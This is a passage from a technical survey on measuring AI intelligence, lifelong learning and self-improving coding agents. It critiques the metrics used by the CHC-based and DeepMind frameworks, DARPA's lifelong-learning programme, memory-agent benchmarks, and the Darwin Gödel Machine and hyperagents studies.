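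Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. Reynolds treats general intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a biological species, the standard example, share many traits because they share ancestry and reproduce with one another. If intelligence is like this, a tester should also check whether a system's abilities hold up after a delay or under changed conditions.

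Reynolds proposes three measures for this. One tests whether the system still knows what someone taught it in an earlier session, without outside help. Another tests whether it makes fewer mistakes when it can correct itself over repeated attempts. The third, the Profile Stability Index, compares the ten domain scores before and after a disturbance:

Profile Stability Index = (1 + r) / 2

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged over several disturbances. The index runs from 0 to 1. Because it is based on a correlation, it reflects only the shape of the profile. If a disturbance halved all of GPT-5's scores, its total would drop from 57% to 28.5%, but the index would still be 1. A new profile uncorrelated with the old one would score 0.5, which a reader could mistake for moderate stability. The index is therefore useful only alongside the scores.

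The measure of lasting learning seems the most valuable of the three for current systems. A language model with fixed weights should reason about as well tomorrow as it does today, but it may have lost everything a user told it in between.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

Hendrycks and colleagues base their scale on a well-educated adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) think existing efforts of this kind are too narrow and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their group at Google DeepMind included Shane Legg, who had co-written the definition of universal intelligence almost two decades earlier.

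They too list ten abilities, which they call faculties, but they draw on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, need several of the basic ones at once. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. This makes sense for studying architectures, since faster chips could raise a system's speed score in the Hendrycks scheme without any change to its design.

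Their testing protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty. The tasks should ideally be private, to prevent contamination, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tool access. The sample should represent the population demographically, but include only people with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

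Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten percentages, which avoids the problem of averaging. They suggest checking whether a system is above the human median, or even at the 99th percentile, in all ten faculties. These standards are stricter than they sound. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. Because the faculties are correlated, more people would pass, but still well under half. A system could therefore fall short on one faculty and still have a better overall profile than most of the sample.

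Percentiles also don't show the size of a gap. If almost everyone scored between 90 and 95 on some task, a system that scored 89 would rank near the bottom of the sample, and so would one that scored 10. Researchers would also need the raw scores to tell a small weakness from a missing ability.

The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and no one can fully apply the framework until more tests exist. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and note that many good existing benchmarks are entirely public. To fill the gaps, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. It had a track for each of these four faculties and a fifth for executive functions, with $200,000 in prizes. Entrants had from March 17 to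 April 16 to design tests and could try them on a range of leading models. The organisers planned to announce the results on June 1. The contest could supply new tasks, but the framework also needs a large human sample for each task, which is probably more expensive.

### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory summarizes how people differ from one another. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, so an examiner can reasonably guess how good someone's memory is from their mathematics score. The same guess would fail for GPT-5, which has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

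Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they don't rely on such guesses, because they test each ability separately and use the theory mainly as a checklist of important abilities. They still have to assume that a task measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. Someone who repeats a list of digits has to remember it, whereas a language model may have the list in its input the whole time. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but it is hard to know how much their success has in common with a person's.

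Burnell and colleagues classify what a system can accomplish, regardless of the mechanism. They expect some categories of human ability to be irrelevant to machines, and note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser-based sensors. A scale based on how a sample of people perform cannot measure those abilities.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and proposes measuring generality instead of intelligence. It separates three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: generality, that a system should do well on a broad range of tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks will remain representative; and realism, that a single underlying capacity explains success. The paper illustrates these with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for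 good average performance across all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general athletic ability, but the three sports turn out not to share one.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators need only the first assumption. As evidence against intelligence tests, they show that models' results on ARC-AGI, a family of abstract puzzle benchmarks, differ from their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This shows that skill at puzzles differs from popularity with users, but one or both could still reflect a general ability.

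One definition of generality is a system's expected performance on tasks drawn from a probability distribution, Q. If Q selects each of the ten CHC domains with equal probability and picks tasks within a domain in proportion to their points, expected performance equals the Hendrycks total. Someone still has to choose the weights by choosing Q, just as someone had to choose the reference machine for universal intelligence.

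Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average is not enough, and they borrow the 1/S measure of generality from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But their formula for the spread, S, is different:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

ψ(h) is the share of tasks that the system solves at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. With this formula, the ideal agent of the 2021 method, which solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, no longer has a spread of zero. Instead, its spread grows as the level rises. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has a generality of about 1.2, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a generality of about 0.1. The second system can do everything the first can and much more, yet it counts as far less general. The 2021 formula is the better choice for anyone who wants to follow this proposal.

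### Memory and tools from outside

A profile also depends on whether a system may use outside help. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by putting everything it needs to remember into its context window, the text it can take in at one time, or by letting it look up facts with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Long contexts take a lot of computation and do not scale to weeks of accumulated experience, and a search tool mainly retrieves facts from a database.

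*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that GPT-5's zero on the long-term memory test was unsurprising because the test banned external tools. The post also questions whether every AGI would have to score 100%, since a machine might use its strengths to get around a weakness. This is a fair objection to the definition of AGI, but it matters less for diagnosis, because someone testing whether a network can store new memories has a good reason to ban external tools.

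Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a system works, its parts may be impossible to separate, and users will have the tools anyway. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Including tools can also change what a test measures. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the results reflect its ability to search and reveal very little about its memory. Reynolds suggests asking whether a tool extends an ability the system already has or merely substitutes for one it lacks.

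GPT-5's zero for storage may be more informative for comparing architectures than its full marks for mathematics. Many current systems learn only during training or from what is in their context. If a system's weights stay fixed while people use it, and it has no other store, it cannot retain what it learns from one session to the next, however much data or computing power went into training it. The zero then follows from the design, although anyone who knew the design could have predicted it without a test. The improvement in mathematics between GPT-4 and GPT-5, by contrast, need not have come from the architecture.

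Suppose a designer proposes an external memory as part of the architecture, and the system scores 80% for storage with the memory attached and 0% without it. The difference shows that the system needs the memory, but not whether the network uses it unusually well. To find out, the testers could attach the same memory to a different network. If that system also scored 80%, the memory would probably explain the result. If it scored 30%, much of the first system's score would be due to its network or to the way its designers had connected the network to the memory.

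## Measuring transfer across five lifelong-learning systems

Unlike GPT-5, some systems keep what they learn from one session to the next. For these systems, researchers also need to measure transfer, including any damage to old skills. Neural networks are prone to this damage, called catastrophic forgetting, because training on a new task changes weights used for an old task.

In 2018 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started the Lifelong Learning Machines programme to develop systems that would avoid this and work out how to measure them. In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) reported on the five systems the programme produced. Each had its own team and simulator.

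| Lead organisation | Simulator | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | AI Habitat (realistic homes) | Recognise or find furniture |
| Teledyne | AirSim (drones) | Recognise emergency vehicles and traffic equipment |
| HRL Laboratories | CARLA (driving) | Drive a car or a motorcycle |
| Argonne National Laboratory | L2Explorer (open 3D world) | Identify targets, get past distractors, forage |
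| SRI International | StarCraft II (strategy game) | Collect resources, defeat two kinds of enemy |

The systems were elaborate; HRL's, for example, had 11 components, some to protect old skills and others to adapt quickly to new tasks. The evaluators, based mainly at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, treated every system as a black box and used only its scores.

### Learning blocks and evaluation blocks

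The evaluators divided each system's lifetime into alternating learning and evaluation blocks. In a learning block, the system practised one task. In an evaluation block, the evaluators switched off its learning and tested it on every task, including those it had not practised yet.

Suppose a system takes one test with a car and another with a motorcycle. It practises with the car, retakes both tests, practises with the motorcycle, and retakes them once more. Any change in its motorcycle score between the first and second rounds is forward transfer, since it has practised only with the car by then. Any change in its car score between the second and third rounds is backward transfer.

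The timing of practice also matters, so the evaluators used two main schedules. The condensed schedule gave each version of a task one long learning block. The dispersed schedule went through all the tasks three times in shorter blocks, in a new random order each time. Because results vary from run to run, Baker and colleagues recommend testing a system over at least 11 separate lifetimes, and they suspect even this is too few.

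### The five measures

New, Baker and colleagues (2022) set out the formulas in *Lifelong Learning Metrics*. They first smooth the scores, trim extreme values and rescale the rest to run from 1 to 101. Let E(n, t) be the score on task t in the evaluation block after learning block n.

Performance maintenance = average of [E(n, t) − E(m, t)]

Here m is the block in which the system last practised task t, and n is a later block that it spent on something else. A negative result indicates forgetting.

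Forward transfer = average of [E(n, t) / E(n − 1, t)], for tasks the system has not practised yet

Backward transfer = average of [E(n, t) / E(n − 1, t)], for tasks it practised earlier

Forward and backward transfer use only the first result for each pair of tasks. If practice with the car raises the motorcycle score from 20 to 30, forward transfer is 1.5. If practice with the motorcycle then lowers the car score from 60 to 54, backward transfer is 0.9 and performance maintenance is −6.

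The other two measures compare the system with a single-task expert, a learner that spends all its practice on one task.

Relative performance = system's total score during practice / expert's total score over the same amount of practice

Sample efficiency = (system's peak / expert's peak) × (expert's practice to reach its peak / system's practice to reach its peak)

A score above 0 for performance maintenance, or above 1 for any of the other four metrics, counts as evidence of lifelong learning in that respect.

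A system can score high on sample efficiency despite a poor final result. One that peaks at half the expert's level after a quarter of the practice scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, well above the threshold. Something similar may have happened with an early version of the StarCraft system, which scored 4.74 for sample efficiency on one schedule but only 0.80 for relative performance.

The programme also tried to measure whether systems recovered from drops in performance faster as they gained experience. This measure came closest to testing whether learning itself improved (a rising S′ in Wang's notation). The evaluators counted how much practice a system needed after each drop to regain its previous level, and fitted a line to the results. But some systems never regained it, and the noise in each estimate made the slope too unreliable to be useful.

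### Why transfer ratios favour weak starters

Suppose practice on another task raises system A's score on a new task from 0.10 to 0.20 and system B's from 0.60 to 0.75. B gained more, but A has the higher ratio because it started so low.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Score after | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Ratio | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Contrast | 0.33 | 0.11 |
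| Share of remaining room | 0.11 | 0.38 |

The contrast is an alternative that New and colleagues propose because a ratio is undefined when the first score is zero:

Contrast(after, before) = (after − before) / (after + before)

The contrast solves the problem of zeros, and since it can never exceed 1, it also stops one extreme result from dominating an average. But it doesn't help B, because it always ranks a pair of results the same way as the ratio does. If r is the ratio, the contrast equals (r − 1) / (r + 1), which rises whenever r rises.

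Rescaling the scores to start at 1 doesn't help much either. A's ratio becomes 21/11, or about 1.9, and B's stays at about 1.25. A system that starts at 1, the bottom of the scale, and gains ten points gets a ratio of 11. The Teledyne and HRL systems both had average forward transfer of 10 or more, which could reflect modest gains from a very low start.

New and colleagues warn that these measures depend heavily on initial performance and that readers should interpret them in the context of the tasks. Baker and colleagues still report ratios because they are easier to understand than contrasts, and mainly check whether each ratio exceeds 1. The dependence on initial performance matters little for this check, since A and B both pass, but it would matter if someone ranked the systems by the size of their ratios.

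### What the systems achieved

The table shows average results for some of the configurations.

| Configuration | Performance maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, recognition with DF-CNN | −0.44 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 1.61 |
| Pennsylvania, recognition with META-KFO | −20.81 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.38 | 3.40 |
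| Pennsylvania, search (third version) | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| HRL, condensed schedule | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| Argonne, L2Explorer | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Argonne, Roundworld | 15 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 5 | 5.8 |
| SRI, condensed schedule (third version) | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

Baker and colleagues report that 52 of the 90 results from the 18 configurations met the threshold. Forward transfer met it in 13 configurations and performance maintenance in only 3. The total of 52 is uncertain, because a caption in the same paper gives 45 out of 85, and the paper's t-values show 49 results significantly above the threshold at the 5% level. The t-values do agree with the counts of 13 and 3.

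The pass rate of 3 out of 18 makes forgetting look slightly worse than it was. To pass, a system had to score significantly above zero, so one that forgot nothing but never improved would have failed. Of the 15 configurations that failed, 4 had scores statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other 11 did forget. The test also ignores how much a system forgot. DF-CNN lost less than half a point on a 100-point scale and META-KFO lost about 21, yet both count as failures.

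The totals also depend on how many versions each team submitted. Six of the 18 configurations were versions of SRI's StarCraft system on two schedules, and none met the threshold for performance maintenance.

### The trade-offs

Baker and colleagues discuss three trade-offs that designers face. The best known is between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (adapting to new tasks). They measure stability by performance maintenance and plasticity by forward transfer. When the Teledyne team removed a component that consolidates memories, performance maintenance rose from 0.56 to 1.68 and forward transfer fell from 11.69 to 10.47.

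The wider evidence for this trade-off is weak. Across the programme's results, the correlation between the two measures was 0.06. HRL's experiment suggests the opposite of a trade-off. The team suspected that on the dispersed schedule, where the first blocks are short, strong protection of old skills preserves half-learned ones and interferes with later practice. When it cut the strength of one protective mechanism to a tenth of its usual level, performance maintenance improved from −2.73 to 0.26, although this narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. Relative performance rose significantly, from 1.57 to 2.07, but sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23.

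Baker and colleagues themselves propose the second trade-off, between learning quickly and learning robustly. META-KFO had about twice the sample efficiency of DF-CNN but forgot far more, so the Pennsylvania team concentrated on DF-CNN. Across all the results, sample efficiency and performance maintenance had a weak negative correlation (−0.25). Baker and colleagues also cite the Pennsylvania search system, whose performance maintenance rose from −14.0 to 4.4 between versions while its sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83. However, the earlier sample efficiency had a standard deviation of 1.96, so the fall is poor evidence of a trade-off.

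The third is between performance and the amount of computation required, which the programme measured only roughly. Preliminary versions of the systems took 1.27 to 2.53 times as long per unit of practice as the same algorithms learning a single task.

### Why nobody named a best system

Baker and colleagues wanted to find each system's strengths and weaknesses and to track its progress. They did not try to identify the best system, because each environment called for different learning strategies. The programme's design would also have made a ranking impossible to interpret. HRL's system was not tested on StarCraft, nor SRI's on driving, so a difference between their scores could have come from the architecture, the simulator or the tasks.

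Argonne's results show how much the simulator can affect scores. The team ran the same algorithm in L2Explorer and in Roundworld, a simpler environment where it recreated the tasks. Relative performance was 1.2 in L2Explorer and 5 in Roundworld, a larger gap than most between teams.

The choice of tasks can also produce transfer. Four of the six StarCraft task versions involved combat with similar rewards, so the SRI team expected high forward transfer even from an ordinary learner. Correcting for this by judging how similar the tasks are is hard. Johnson, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) caution in *L2Explorer* that tasks which look alike to a person may not help an algorithm learn, and that two tasks may be similar for one algorithm but not for another.

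Comparing each system with a single-task expert removes some of these differences, because both face the same simulator and tasks. Baker and colleagues found this comparison, which they call relative performance, to be their most robust measure. HRL's experts used the same architecture as its full system, so the comparison shows how learning several tasks affected that design, but not whether the design was better than another team's.

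Experiments within one simulator are better suited to that. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent for Real-Time Strategy* (Sur, Daniels and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework for swapping components of the StarCraft system while keeping the environment the same. The system learns the current task during a wake phase, and during a sleep phase it replays old experiences and combines what it has learned.

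In one such comparison, Baker and colleagues report that the basic system scored −5.68 for performance maintenance on the condensed schedule. A version that slept when it detected a change in its environment, instead of at fixed times, scored −0.53. An ordinary single-task learner scored −3.41, so the basic lifelong-learning system apparently forgot more. But the standard errors ranged from 1.7 to 4.5 points, so even the five-point improvement from detecting changes could be due to chance.

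### Language-model agents with memory

The programme's systems mostly learned by changing their weights. Many language-model agents instead keep their weights fixed and store experience outside the network, as notes, transcripts or reusable instructions. In such an agent, an old memory may remain unchanged but become harder to find, or newer memories may cause the model to misuse it.

Researchers have adapted the older measures to this kind of learning. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) defines backward transfer as the change in accuracy on an earlier task when the agent uses a later state of its memory. Because this is a difference, a low starting score doesn't inflate it as it would a ratio.

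*LifeMem* (2026) divides the change in score by an earlier score, so the problem returns when the earlier score is low. It reports results for an agent that used GPT-4o-mini with a memory method called Synapse and worked through nine sets of tasks in turn. By the end, the agent's score on API-Bank, which tests the use of software tools, had fallen from 45.42 to 36.64, a loss of 19%. The agent scored 3.97 on the last set, Mind2Web. If it had earned that score on an earlier set, later losing one point would have counted as a 25% loss.

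In the same results, backward transfer is positive or negative depending on when it is measured. The agent first scored 48.51 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. Its score rose to 50.75 after it worked on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, then fell to 40.30 after three more task sets and a collection of shopping tasks, and finished at 44.78.

*PATH-Bench* (2026) deals with the order of tasks more systematically. It first measures how much several models gain or lose on each task from experience with each of the others. It then builds some sequences in which most of the earlier tasks should help and others in which most should interfere. This avoids the need for human judgements of similarity, but a relationship that holds for those models may not hold for a new one.

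Measures with the same name can differ between papers. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026), which tests systems that learn to predict their surroundings, defines forward transfer as how fast a system learns a final task compared with learning it from scratch. DARPA's version uses only the score before practice begins. META-KFO was designed to learn faster once it saw data from a new task, so it got exactly 1.00 on DARPA's measure and might have done well on the newer one. For backward transfer, a low value is good in the newer work but bad in DARPA's.

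Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compare each agent with itself. Each of their six tasks is a sequence of related problems in a field such as software engineering, disease forecasting or poker. They run the agent once with its memory of earlier problems and once with a fresh start on every problem, and calculate:

Normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

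This measure, the share of remaining room in the earlier table, divides a system's gain by the largest gain it could still have made. It tends to favour systems that start with high scores. With a maximum score of 1, a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 would count as 0.50, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.50 would count as about 0.44.

Asawa and colleagues also tested several kinds of memory with the same language model, which is closer to a comparison of architectures than DARPA's programme was. These are the results for GPT-5.4, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

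| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 (extracts and retrieves memories) | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Codex (a coding harness that condenses long histories) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE (keeps a playbook of lessons) | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad (the model keeps its own notes) | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

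Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the highest gain in the study, 25.4%, with its full history, compared with 18.2% with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The evidence is fairly good for notepads and ACE but not for Mem0, which matched the full history when both were tested with GPT-5.4. The sequences were also only tens of problems long. A full history would presumably become less practical over months of work, and a system that selects what to remember might then have more of an advantage.

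They also separated what they call stability, the gain on the first problem after a change in conditions, from plasticity, the gain after the agent had received feedback under the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability. Nearly all of its 20.1% overall gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, which the overall figure alone does not show. None of the agents in the study learned by changing their weights, so the results don't show whether that approach would have done better.

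### When a task is really new

Forward transfer is supposed to measure how much earlier learning helps with a new task. Outside researchers often can't tell whether a task is new to a language model, because they rarely know everything in its training data, which may include descriptions, solutions or close copies of almost any public task. DARPA's teams had a milder version of this problem, since some of their systems started from networks pretrained on large image collections.

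Pretraining can make transfer look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a model scores 80% on task B at first and 82% after working on task A. Perhaps A taught it little that was useful for B, or perhaps it already knew B from pretraining and had little left to learn. If its score instead rises from 40% to 70%, A may have taught it a new method or merely reminded it of one it had learned in pretraining. Either explanation would produce the same scores.

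Asawa and colleagues run the agent without memory so that they can subtract what the model can already do unaided. However, earlier problems might still remind the model of something it already knew. They therefore require each task to depend on details that a model could not have learned in general training. They contrast this with earlier benchmarks such as LifelongAgentBench (2025), which organises its tasks around named database and command-line skills.

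In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more reward for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes its table names and some of its formats, so the agent has to discard part of what it learned.

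A model cannot work out which prices are in cents from general knowledge of databases, but that knowledge can help it find out quickly. A stronger model may therefore gain more from the same memory. Later models may also already know the benchmark's conventions, because it is open source and could be in their training data.

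## Agents that rewrite their own code: measuring self-improvement

A language-model agent can build up a memory without any change to the software that runs it. Some researchers now let agents rewrite that software as well. An agent that improves its own code may then be better at making the next improvement, so evaluators need to measure both how much better it gets at its tasks and whether it gets better at improving itself, which in Wang's notation would be a rising S′.

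*Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but makes a change only after proving that it will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic system. For example, a new tool may help a coding agent that runs on one language model but hinder an agent that runs on another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proof with trial and error. Its agent changes its own code, then takes a coding test.

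### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) rewrites the harness and leaves the language model's weights alone. Its first agent is deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
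2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. Promising agents then attempt more, up to 200 on one of the benchmarks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

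The experiment ends after 80 iterations. The agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or for keeping the archive.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix problems in existing Python projects, sometimes across several files. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks require a solution in a single file.

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
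|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (subset) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (50 tasks) | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot (all tasks) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

In 2025, the SWE-bench result was comparable to that of the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organisers had reproduced.

The first agent did about equally well on both sets of Polyglot tasks, but the best agent did noticeably worse on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks that had guided the search. Selecting the agent with the highest score tends to cause such a drop when scores are noisy. If ten agents would each solve 30.7% of tasks in the long run, and their scores varied independently, the best of them would score about 41% on a set of 50. The 50% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it may be somewhat too high as well.

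The best agents also use more computing power on each task. The DGM discovered more precise ways to view and edit files, but it also discovered that an agent can attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best solution. If the first agent had an independent 20% chance of success on every attempt, at least one of three attempts would be correct 48.8% of the time. In practice, an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks, and the language model can choose a wrong solution, so repeated attempts probably explain much less of the gain than this calculation implies. Giving the first agent the same computing power per task would show how much of the gain comes from the extra computing power.

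Two ablations tested the DGM's design. In one, the first agent made every modification, even after better agents appeared. This version improved early on, but its gains soon tapered off. The other removed the archive, so each modification built on the latest working agent, and a bad change made later progress harder. The full DGM beat both versions on both benchmarks. The first ablation is more relevant here because it tests whether letting improved agents make the next modifications helps. Such comparisons are slow and expensive to repeat, since a single SWE-bench run takes about two weeks and incurs significant language-model fees.

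Zhang, Hu and colleagues also put different language models into the first harness and the best one, and tested them on 200 SWE-bench tasks.

| Language model | First harness | Best harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |

The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the code it produced also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as many points as o3-mini. It scored lower than o3-mini in the simple initial harness and far higher in the evolved one, which suggests that the initial harness had limited its performance.

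Improvements transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. An agent that evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did nearly as well in the other languages as one that evolved on tasks in all of them.

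### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) chooses parents partly by their current scores, but these can be a poor guide to how well an agent's descendants will perform. Ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents at iterations 4 and 56, yet their line went on to beat every earlier agent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Piekos and colleagues introduced in 2025, responds to a more general finding of this kind: an agent's current score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. It therefore judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity, or CMP. A simple estimate of it is:

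Clade success rate = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the program uses these rates for Thompson sampling. For each clade, it draws a random value from the range that the results so far make plausible, then expands a clade with a high draw. A clade with 6 successes in 10 attempts has a wider plausible range than one with 60 in 100, so its draws are sometimes very high and the program explores it more. Wang, Piekos and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew every agent's true CMP could simulate Schmidhuber's original machine. A real program has to estimate CMP from the few descendants that already exist.

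A high clade success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is good at producing improvements. In this invented example, every agent attempts the same number of tasks.

| | Agent A's line | Agent B's line |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score | 50% | 20% |
| Child's score | 50% | 35% |
| Grandchild's score | 50% | 60% |
| Clade success rate | 50% | 38% |
| Largest gain over the original agent | 0 points | 40 points |

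A has the higher clade success rate because its descendants inherited a good program, although none of them improved on it. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 follow-up to the DGM, instead selects agents to reuse on a new task by the largest gain, discounted for each generation the gain took. With a discount of 10% per generation, B's 40 points would count as 32.4. This measure rewards growth, but it also favours agents that started badly and had easy gains to make.

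### Improving the part that makes improvements

The DGM cannot edit the human-written procedure that turns its benchmark records into an instruction about what to change next. Its design also rests on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the benchmark gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for coding, but learning to write better poems would not make an agent better at editing its own code. Even the Polyglot experiment fits the assumption imperfectly, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the modifications while o3-mini attempted the tasks.

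Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the tasks and a meta agent that can modify both parts. To measure how good a meta agent is at its job, they defined improvement@k, or imp@k:

imp@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

The meta agent may create up to k new task agents. The best one is chosen using a separate validation set, so the test tasks don't affect the choice. The meta agent stays fixed during the measurement, so comparing the imp@k of an early meta agent with that of a later one shows whether the system has become better at making improvements.

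The researchers first ran hyperagents on two kinds of task: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. They then measured imp@50 on the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They transferred the hyperagent's two parts separately to find out which one mattered.

| Part transferred from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
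|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs it had acquired a log of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked, both useful for any task. Agents from a DGM hand-adapted to the two earlier tasks had a median imp@50 of zero. This is fairly direct evidence that hyperagents got better at improving, and that the DGM's progress did not carry over in the same way.

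The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The starting agents scored about zero because they did not give their answers in the required format, so their scores don't measure how well the language model could grade mathematics. Fixing the format alone can produce a large jump. In the paper-review task, test accuracy rose from 0% to 71%, but the figures in one hyperagent's notes imply that the conferences had accepted about half of the papers, so random guesses in the right format would have scored about 50%. The interval for transferring only the task agent may be wide because some runs fixed the format and others never did.

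A strong starting agent leaves much less room for improvement. ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed program for the mathematics task, scored 67% on the test. When the researchers used it as the starting task agent, 200 iterations raised the score to 70%. This 3-point gain is about a twentieth of the 63 points in the table, although the resulting grader was better.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let the meta agent keep modifying itself on the mathematics task for 200 iterations. Runs that started with transferred hyperagents reached 64%, and runs that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have saved time without clearly improving the system's final performance. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

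### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Which of two agents improved more can depend on how we calculate the gain. Suppose agent C rises from 20% to 50%, as the DGM did on SWE-bench, and agent D rises from 60% to 80%. C gains more percentage points (30 versus 20), but D eliminates a larger share of its failures (50% versus 37.5%).

| Measure | Agent C | Agent D | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
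| Final score | 50% | 80% | D |
| Gain in points | 30 | 20 | C |
| Final score / first score | 2.5 | 1.33 | C |
| Share of errors removed | 37.5% | 50% | D |

Agent C's failure rate fell from 80% to 50%, a gain of 30 percentage points that removed 37.5% of its errors. Agent D's fell from 40% to 20%, which is a smaller gain in points but removed half of its errors. Percentage points are the natural measure of how many more tasks an agent can solve. The share of errors removed, called normalised gain in *Continual Learning Bench*, makes sense if the remaining tasks are the hardest, though it favours agents that start with high scores.

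The DGM and hyperagents show a similar reversal on Polyglot. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, both started at 14.0%, and the DGM reached 38.0% while hyperagents reached a median of 34.0%. On the full benchmark, the DGM gained 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%, and hyperagents gained 18.3, from 8.4% to 26.7%. The DGM finished higher on both sets, but hyperagents gained more on the full benchmark. The 1.8-point difference in gain means little because the two agents started 5.8 points apart.

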